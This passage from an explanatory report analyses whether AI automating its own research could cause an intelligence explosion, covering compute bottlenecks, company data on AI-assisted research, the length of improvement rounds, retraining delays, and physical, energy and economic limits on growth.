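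Better algorithms can solve the computing bottleneck if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same ability, because each experiment then needs less computing power. If they have to test ideas near the frontier, this advantage disappears, because the same algorithms also let the lab train a more capable frontier model with its chips. The number of frontier-scale experiments a lab can run is its research computing power divided by the computing power for one training run, and better algorithms do not change that ratio.

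OpenAI's data suggest that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted where researchers could run its most capable models, the Astra class. In the following week, the computing power assigned to training experiments on these models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently already had other uses for it. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

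### Research that does not divide neatly into tasks

The arithmetic so far is based on a list of research tasks that AI can take over one by one. Some critics doubt that such a list captures what researchers do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Simon Willison quoted on a blog in 2025, gave radiology as an example. Narayanan knew of no specific task at which human radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. Narayanan suggested that most people, thinking about their own jobs, would deny that automating each well-defined task would automate the whole job, and that the idea seems plausible only for jobs they understand less well.

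Radiology is an imperfect comparison because hospitals face rules and legal risks that AI labs do not, and employment can rise when cheaper scans lead to more scanning. An AI lab can also redesign its whole research process around AI. Still, the forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues similarly that breaking a large AI research project into tasks leaves a lot of "dark matter" that fits no category. This includes taste and the ability to come up with ideas, which the post says nobody quite knows how to train a model for.

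Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Explosive growth would require AI to keep improving AI without losing efficiency, whereas Lambert expects more waste and repetition as labs add more agents and computing power. AI agents are already good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test. The best researchers have the different skill of making many improvements work together. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at other things.

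Such losses slow the loop but don't necessarily stop it. If doubling research input would double efficiency twice without friction, r is 2. Losing 30% of that gain to friction lowers r to 1.4, which is still enough for acceleration. The same loss would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.84, which is too low. Lambert doesn't estimate the size of the losses, so his argument gives a reason for doubt but doesn't predict where progress will level off. Whether progress looks linear, as he expects, also depends on the scale used to measure it.

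*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 that provides some direct evidence of the gap between improving a score and doing research. The study gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they struggled to decide what evidence would answer a question and didn't start over when an approach had clearly failed. Salvaggio argues that recent progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on such problems automatically. A computer can check code much more easily than it can check a choice of what to study.

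*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is judging ideas, since AI can already generate plenty of them. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the possibility of AI recursively improving itself.

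People at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more reason to believe in them. The interviews are weak evidence of how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited a non-random group of 182 people and used AI to classify some of the answers. The answers are also more than a year old, and AI has since become much better at long tasks.

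In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that agents able to pass existing tests of coding and debugging might automate half of their working hours. Under the strictest version of the speed limit, that would at most double the pace of research. The interviewees also said that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results, which a list of tasks doesn't show. If so, having AI write the code would not save them all the time they spend writing it themselves.

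### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Companies now publish figures on how much of their research work AI does. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged and its engineers were delivering about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

These figures describe coding, which is only part of research. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40% of the working day on code and can now produce the same code in an eighth of the time. The day's work then takes 65% as long, making the researcher about 1.5 times as fast. For the researcher's speed to double, coding must have taken up about 57% of the day. Researchers can gain more than this by choosing projects that need a lot of code, but they gain less if some of the extra code is worth little. The share of code that AI writes does not measure the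 overall speedup either, since a person may still spend hours deciding what the code should do and checking it.

OpenAI's September 2026 report covers more of the research process. Besides the 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, it reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown as well, so the increase in experiments can't all be attributed to agents.

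Some evidence shows AI removing a bottleneck. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with the company's research software. Staff report that coding agents are very good at this troubleshooting. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other system improvements. Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them also generally rose between January and July, according to an AI system that classified the outcomes.

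People remained closely involved in longer tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for a tiny part of the text that agents produced, but this share is a poor measure of how much planning AI does, because plans are short. A one-page plan can determine how a lab uses a month of computing power, while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines.

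Neither company's figures measure how much faster AI itself is improving. METR examined that separately at Anthropic and found no clear bottleneck, but staff and computing power were both still growing during the study period.

Cunningham and colleagues use such reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents. In their model, this gives the loop about 60% of the strength it needs, although they see evidence that the figure has been rising. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and published it two months before METR's findings about Anthropic.

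AI companies have better data. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its research on models into 378 categories of work, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. The company has published only the totals. With the individual ratings, outsiders could see which work still depends on people. Repeated ratings would show whether that share is shrinking fast enough to keep raising the limit it places on the speed of research.

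## How long each round of improvement takes

Even a lab that had automated all its work and had plenty of chips would need time for each round of improvement. Its AI researchers would have to design a change, train a model that uses it, and test the result before the new model could take over the research. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with the spread of diseases and nuclear chain reactions, and argues that recent models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

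The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p has no generation time, so every gain speeds up growth at once, like continuously compounded interest. For exponential growth, this simplification causes little error. At an interest rate of 100% a year, money grows 2.44-fold in a year if interest is compounded quarterly, 2.61-fold if monthly, and 2.72-fold if continuously.

The length of each round makes an enormous difference to hyperbolic growth. If p is 2, k is 1 a year and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one year under the equation. But if the speed of growth changes only at the start of each quarter, A is 3.7 at the end of the year. If it changes at the start of each month, A is 6.9.

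Smooth equations work well when the rounds are very short. In Ord's example, a microphone picks up sound from a speaker 30 metres away, so the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which a smooth curve describes well enough. In AI development, a round can take months or years.

### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The idea that AI could shorten its own rounds of improvement goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so once machines could do as much computer science as all the human researchers, costs would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial researchers, who would cut costs even faster.

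Ord gives a simplified version in which machines do all the research. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

In Solomonoff's equations, the time until growth becomes infinite also depends on spending. If one year's spending can buy computing power equivalent to the whole human community at the starting prices, growth becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that these periods begin only when machines are already close to human ability.

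Solomonoff used 11 years as the working estimate but did not expect anything to become infinite. Infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and these equations relied on new computing technologies continuing to appear. Solomonoff still thought it very likely that the research community could become at least 100 times as large in those 11 years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) found that a singularity does not require computer speed to double in every round. In this model, computers produce knowledge, and knowledge makes computers faster. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, then decided that this was too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. But the model still produced a singularity when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, which Moravec had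 not expected. When speed grew in direct proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

If machine speed grows with the square of knowledge, infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time. For example, if each new unit of knowledge counts as one round, the first round takes two years, and the machines in round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, then the second round takes six months, the third takes less than three months, and all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the second round takes a year, the third takes eight months, and the total grows slowly but without limit. The first hundred rounds take about ten years and the first million about 29.

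### A floor of three months

In Ord's version of Solomonoff's model, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. Nobody could design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in two minutes. Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months.

| Years since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
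| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

After three and a half years, speed doubles every three months, an ordinary exponential. Speed still grows sixteenfold a year, but a thousandfold increase takes five and a quarter years instead of just under four.

The minimum length of a round therefore matters long before an accelerating curve reaches infinity. If each round brings one doubling, the curve is accurate up to a thousandfold increase only if a round can eventually take a day or two. This is true even when the ceiling on growth is much higher.

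### Why larger gains are not enough

Larger gains per round make growth faster, but they cannot produce a singularity if the rounds have a fixed length. Suppose A starts at 2 and squares itself every three months. It reaches 65,536 after one year and a 78-digit number after two. But A is still finite at any date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

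Ord turned this reasoning into a theorem in August 2026. Let T_n be the time that round n takes and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Then A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n is infinite

The times of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to more than any finite level. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Meeting one by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

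The boundlessness condition is fairly easy to meet in theory. Adding 1 in each round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in round n. The Zeno condition is much stricter. Rounds that take 1/n months are too long, because their total grows without limit, whereas rounds that take 1/n^1.01 months are just short enough. The borderline has the same mathematical form as the one in the blow-up condition for smooth equations.

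Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all in just over two months, but it does not become infinite at any finite date. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n. A becomes infinite after about 100 months, but seven weeks before then it is only a little above 400. The curve without a singularity is therefore far more explosive if what matters is reaching a particular level of ability.

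Smooth equations can include a delay too, and Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay removes the singularity from their models. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how much a delay limits the feedback, using a number R that measures the boost an improvement gives to later research relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. But with a cycle of length τ, this effect cannot grow faster than (ln R)/τ, however much research the lab does.

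If R is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect can double at most once every six months. In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or chips brings growth closer to that limit but doesn't raise it. Cutting the cycle to three months raises the limit to one doubling every three months.

### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain. If round n takes T_n and raises A from A_(n−1) to A_n, the doubling time is

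D_n = T_n / log₂(A_n / A_(n−1))

A round that takes one month and doubles A has the same doubling time as a round that takes two months and quadruples it.

If A starts at 2 and squares every three months, the first round doubles it, the second quadruples it, and the next two multiply it by 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then to about three weeks, then to about eleven days, and it keeps halving. A shrinking doubling time means that growth is faster than exponential, but whether infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite period depends on the generation time, which is the length of each round. Here every round takes three months, so there is no singularity.

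The doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen from about seven months to less than four. Labs may have built new models more often, made larger gains with each one, or both, but forecasters cannot tell which from the doubling time alone. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures would help forecasters judge how much further acceleration is possible.

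### Which rounds can get shorter

AI can help improve AI in several ways, each with its own generation time. The table's figures for scaffolding, pretraining and chip-making equipment come from Ord, and the other two are rough typical values.

| What AI improves | Length of a round | Main obstacle to further gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions | Seconds | The model itself stays the same |
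| Fine-tuning, the shorter training after pretraining | Days to weeks | Training and testing time |
| Pretraining, the long first stage of training | Months | Computation needed for a full run |
| Chip design | One to several years | Manufacturing and testing |
| New chip-making equipment | Decades | Physical research and construction |

The fastest improvement loops are the least likely to last. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffolding thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better scaffolding can help a model use its abilities, but it can provide only some of the gains that a better model would.

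The slowest rounds of improvement involve physical work. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest details on today's chips, took more than 30 years to go from the first experiments in the 1980s to mass production. AI could shorten the design work and plan better experiments, but engineers would still have to build machines, test them and equip factories. Even with existing equipment, an advanced chip typically takes several months to manufacture.

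Training lies between these extremes, and it matters most for a software intelligence explosion. As Eth and Davidson noted, the length of a training run is partly a choice. A lab weighs the benefit of a better model against the delay. If rapid progress would soon make the model out of date, the lab would have good reason to finish training earlier.

### Whether retraining would block an explosion

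When Davidson wrote Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), training a leading model took about three months. Davidson concluded that the need to retrain would slow a software intelligence explosion but probably not prevent one, because labs can use more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs instead of training more capable models.

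A lab can also split a gain in training efficiency between shorter runs and more capable models. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The lab uses a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

Davidson's central estimate is that, without retraining, the pace of progress doubles each time software efficiency doubles about five times, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2. To double the pace of the whole process, the lab must also halve its training time. This requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if the feedback is very strong. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two.

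Davidson also simulated the period after AI takes over all AI research and found much longer delays. The table shows how many months pass before the model reaches infinity.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

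The rows also start at different speeds. In the last row, software initially doubles more than twice as fast as in the others. Within each row, retraining makes the climb take roughly two to three and a half times as long.

The delay is much longer than 20% because the simulation starts with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025, but with the first training run at its original length. The simpler calculation assumes that runs have become shorter as progress has sped up. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay if full automation came suddenly than if it came gradually and labs had time to adapt. Davidson thought the climb was unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs had become shorter beforehand or labs could make large improvements without retraining.

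These results do not contradict Ord's theorem, because Davidson's models have no minimum training time. The simulation assumes that the lab keeps adding to the training of one model instead of starting again, so it has no separate rounds. In practice, some training steps have to wait for others, and Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if labs cannot spread the work across enough chips. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that a lab may be unable to both keep shortening its training runs and improve its models fast enough to sustain the acceleration.

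A minimum training time matters more when the feedback is stronger, so this objection applies most to the steepest forecasts. Suppose software efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible. If the pace of the whole process doubles with every six of those doublings, a 100-day training run shrinks to about 15 days, and a one-week minimum makes no difference. But if the pace doubles with every two, the run would have to shrink to about eight hours, and a one-week minimum would end the acceleration well before then.

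### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he describes a more plausible path for an intelligence explosion. At first, people do the research and AI ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Eventually the rounds reach their minimum length. If each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally, improvements start to run out and ability levels off.

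A hyperbola might fit much of the accelerating phase, but it would fail as the rounds approached their minimum length, even if ability could still improve a lot. The growth rate would keep rising for a while, but by less and less. The result would resemble Hanson's jump from one exponential to a much faster one. The second exponential also requires each round to raise ability by the same percentage. If each round of fixed length added only a fixed amount, ability would rise in a straight line.

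Nobody knows how short the rounds could become, so this argument does not set a maximum speed for AI progress. It makes a singularity less likely, but Ord stresses that progress could be dangerously fast without one. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten years of algorithmic progress in one year requires only this kind of speed-up. Safety research and public institutions might not keep up, and larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the problems of intermediate systems.

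## Physical limits on computation and energy

However short each round of AI improvement becomes, the gains will eventually run out, and how far AI gets first depends on several limits. The ones physicists can calculate are far above what today's computers can do. The limits of ordinary silicon chips are much closer, and the supply of chips, electricity and money could slow growth even sooner.

### The least energy a computation can use

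A computer has to release some heat whenever it erases a bit of information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum is

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. This minimum exists because, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the basic laws of physics do not let information disappear. An erased bit must either move to another part of the computer or end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

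Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, assume that the energy per operation is proportional to the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation would take about 4.4 × 10^−14 joules. They estimate that at least 30 transistors must switch during a 4-bit multiplication. If each switch used only Landauer's minimum, the operation would take 8.6 × 10^−20 joules, about 500,000 times less than on the H100.

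Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer can in principle avoid it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that can be run backwards. These steps lose no information, so in principle they need not release any heat. Lloyd describes the circuit as borrowing energy from the battery and returning it after each step. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy, but today's AI chips do not use this method. A reversible computer would also make mistakes, and correcting them means erasing bits, which releases heat.

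### How far silicon can go

Ho and colleagues examined how efficient ordinary chips could become without such a change in design. They found that these chips use energy mainly to switch transistors and charge the wires between them. A transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably. The energy lost in the wires depends on their length and on the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce this loss 49-fold. In theory, transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues think a practical chip would make so many errors at that voltage that correcting them would probably use up the energy saved.

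Drawing values for each of these quantities at random from plausible ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, they would reach the 207-fold improvement by about 2043.

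Progress can slow well before it reaches a physical limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated that processors would reach Landauer's limit in less than 18 years if their energy efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, the average rate from 1946 to 2009. But by 2016 the doubling time had already lengthened to about 2.7 years. At that pace, reaching the limit would take about 31 years.

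An efficiency limit also sets a minimum price for computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in August 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would become about 11 times cheaper. If they also reached the central estimate of silicon's efficiency limit, it would become about 2,200 times cheaper, and only cheaper electricity could reduce the price further.

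### Limits on speed

Energy limits how fast a computer can work as well as how much it can do per joule. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ logical operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd used this limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer that turned its entire mass into usable energy (E = mc²) could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

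The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar bound of about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram in the 1960s. Lloyd notes that critics found mistakes in Bremermann's argument, including a misreading of the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's own limit is four times as high and relies on a later proof by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin.

Nobody expects to build such a machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at a temperature of more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require an energy flow of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter, in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit and can change it 10^15 times a second, for a total of about 10^40 operations a second.

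| Limit | What it limits | Distance above an H100, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon chips, central estimate | Operations per joule | 2.3 |
| Landauer's limit, with 30 bits erased per operation | Operations per joule | 5.7 |
| Lloyd's computer made of ordinary matter | Operations per second per kilogram | about 25 |
| Bremermann's bound | Operations per second per kilogram | about 35 |
| Lloyd's bound | Operations per second per kilogram | about 36 |

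The last three rows are rough estimates. They use a mass of one kilogram for an H100 and count each arithmetic operation as one step, although it consists of many logical steps. The H100 is so far from the physical limits that an error of a few factors of ten makes little difference.

Exponential growth can cross even these gaps fairly quickly. A gap of 36 orders of magnitude is about 120 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, computers would reach Lloyd's bound in about 240 years.

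### The energy ceiling in doublings

Available energy also limits computation. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2, the second largest. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

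The world's average electricity use is about 3.5 million megawatts, some 3,400 times as much as New Carlisle can draw. New Carlisle's capacity would reach that level after only about 12 doublings. It would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 27 doublings, and the entire output of the Sun after about 58.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. The table shows how many years it would take to reach each ceiling at that rate, at half that rate, and on a hyperbola with p = 1.2 whose first doubling takes a year.

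| Ceiling | Doublings | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's average electricity use | 11.7 | 23 | 12 | 6.2 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 27.3 | 55 | 27 | 7.6 |
| Entire output of the Sun | 58.4 | 117 | 58 | 7.7 |

The hyperbola reaches every ceiling sooner than the exponential because its doublings keep getting shorter. Higher ceilings also delay it very little. Raising the ceiling from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output adds 31 years to the exponential with yearly doublings, but only about two months to the hyperbola. More generally, Ord argues that hyperbolic growth will probably stop fitting earlier than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

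Extrapolating from a single data centre overstates the room left for growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of AI worldwide at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. If the total is 30 gigawatts, AI would match the world's present electricity use after seven more doublings. However, a 207-fold improvement in chip efficiency would allow nearly eight extra doublings of computing power without any extra electricity.

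### Chips, electricity and money

Economic limits will constrain AI companies long before the supply of solar energy does. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The annual growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

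Total installed computing power responds more slowly than sales. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put its growth at about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If sales grow by 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must eventually fall to about the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the latest annual figure for computing capacity as 2.6-fold. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, so a count of arithmetic operations can miss improvements that matter for a particular use. Demand still seems to be growing faster than supply, and Epoch AI expects a shortage that would make the best models more expensive to use.

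The power capacity of the largest single site may already be growing more slowly than the trend of doubling every 12 months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest on Epoch's list of data centres under construction, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times New Carlisle's present capacity after about a year and a half, or a doubling every 16 months. A company could still start a larger site, or expand an existing one, in time to change this.

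Many data center developers plan to generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts with plans for their own generation. However, the announced projects may not all be built, and developers also face waiting lists for generating equipment because manufacturing capacity is limited.

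Money also limits growth in computation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. In June 2026 Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending.

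Anthropic's spending on computing shows how soon such growth has to slow. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. It has been growing about fourfold annually, and at that rate it would exceed the world economy's present annual output of about $120 trillion in less than six years. AI could make the economy grow faster, but the economy would have to grow enormously for this trend to last a decade.

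The effect of public opposition is harder to quantify. Residents who worry about electricity bills, water use or noise can persuade local governments to refuse a data centre. A refusal in one town may only move the project to another, so opposition is more likely to slow overall construction if it is widespread. Data centres that generate their own electricity may reduce complaints about bills, but they still need permits and can add complaints about pollution.

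Most of these limits affect how fast computing power grows rather than how high it can go. Ord notes that a maximum speed turns a rising curve into a straight line, while a ceiling flattens it. If the world could make only a fixed number of chips each year, the number in use would rise roughly linearly until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived.

### Checking a forecast for 2030

Epoch AI examined several of these limits together in an August 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. It concluded that by then a company could probably train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip production. Epoch AI expected that single sites drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts would be possible by 2030.

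So far the forecast looks reasonable. The New Carlisle data center passed one gigawatt four years ahead of the forecast date. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 requires a 400-fold increase, or about threefold growth a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

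Electricity still looks like the hardest requirement to meet. New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, it would complete about 2.4 × 10^27 operations, and the forecast run needs more than 80 times as many. At the same efficiency, a site that could finish the run in 100 days would need about 86 gigawatts. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve this, and training for 300 days would cut it to a third. With both changes and chips that were twice as efficient, about 7 gigawatts would be enough.

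If the power of the largest site doubles every year, it will reach 7 gigawatts in the second half of 2029, in time for a long training run to finish in 2030. If it doubles every 16 months, as current construction implies, it will reach that level only in mid-2030, too late for such a run. The forecast is therefore still achievable, but companies would have to build faster than their present projects imply or split the run between several distant sites.

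### Room for growth in software and hardware

Software can keep improving even if hardware reaches a ceiling. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, compares three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips, and, with the help of robots, building more chip factories. The table gives their rough estimates. The last column assumes that AI has automated the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict holds it back.

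| What AI improves | Typical delay | Room to grow, in factors of ten | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | 12 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | 6 | 65% |
| Chip production | Years | 5 on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy | 80% |

AI will probably automate software first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on it. Building factories comes last and takes longest, but that feedback loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better designs add to that growth. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% if software and chip technology improve together, and at 90% if the factory-building loop is included. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen later if software alone doesn't produce one, though construction would initially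 limit its pace.

The hardware estimates agree fairly well with the physical limits. Forethought expects the energy efficiency of current types of chips to improve by about two orders of magnitude, close to the 2.3 that Ho and colleagues found, or by six if chips approach Landauer's limit. If AI now draws 30 gigawatts, increasing both the number of chips and their power supply 100,000-fold would use about 2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

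The software figure is much less certain. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations as the person grows up, so matching human learning would reduce training computation by a factor of about 10^5. Forethought estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that improvements beyond the brain could reduce it by a further factor of about 10^7. At that limit, training the AI would take 10^17 operations, which a single H100 can perform in less than two minutes. No law of physics rules this out, but there is little evidence that such an efficient method exists.

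The comparison with the brain leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any child began to learn. If that counts as part of the training, human learning is less efficient than it looks, and the first five factors of ten are less certain.

Software progress can stop accelerating long before software reaches its maximum efficiency. Progress accelerates only while the returns to research, r, are above 1. Suppose that r falls in proportion to the number of tenfold efficiency gains remaining. If r starts at 2 with 12 tenfold gains remaining, it falls to 1 after six of them, when software is a million times as efficient. If only four remain at the start, r falls to 1 after a hundredfold gain. If r starts at 1.2, the value that Davidson and Houlden use, acceleration stops after a hundredfold gain when 12 remain at the start, and after a gain of less than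 fivefold when four remain.

Forethought considers a similar path plausible, in which a fast software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude. Further progress would then require better chips and new factories, and would start slowly before becoming extremely fast.

### Limits on ability

More computing power does not guarantee more ability. Ord lists several points where an intelligence explosion might stop, and only some of them depend on hardware. Neural networks, for example, might turn out to be far less capable than the best algorithm that could run on the same chips. The training data might lack information that people rarely write down, or that only makes sense in context. A system might also become so large and complicated that each further improvement causes as many problems as it solves.

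Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts it could not work out, and it could lose a game that started from a bad enough position. Some systems are also chaotic, which means small measurement errors quickly grow into large prediction errors. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. In such a field, exponential growth in ability brings only linear growth in results.

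An intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions that started from different algorithms could stop at different levels. Ord warns that people often assume an explosion would continue until it reached those limits, and then imagine the outcome as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI at its upper limit would probably be like an extremely intelligent person who can remember all of human knowledge. In its account, AI has already learned from much of what people have written, and new knowledge has to come from slow experiments in the real world. The essay claims that simulations cannot replace these experiments because they contain only what their designers already know.

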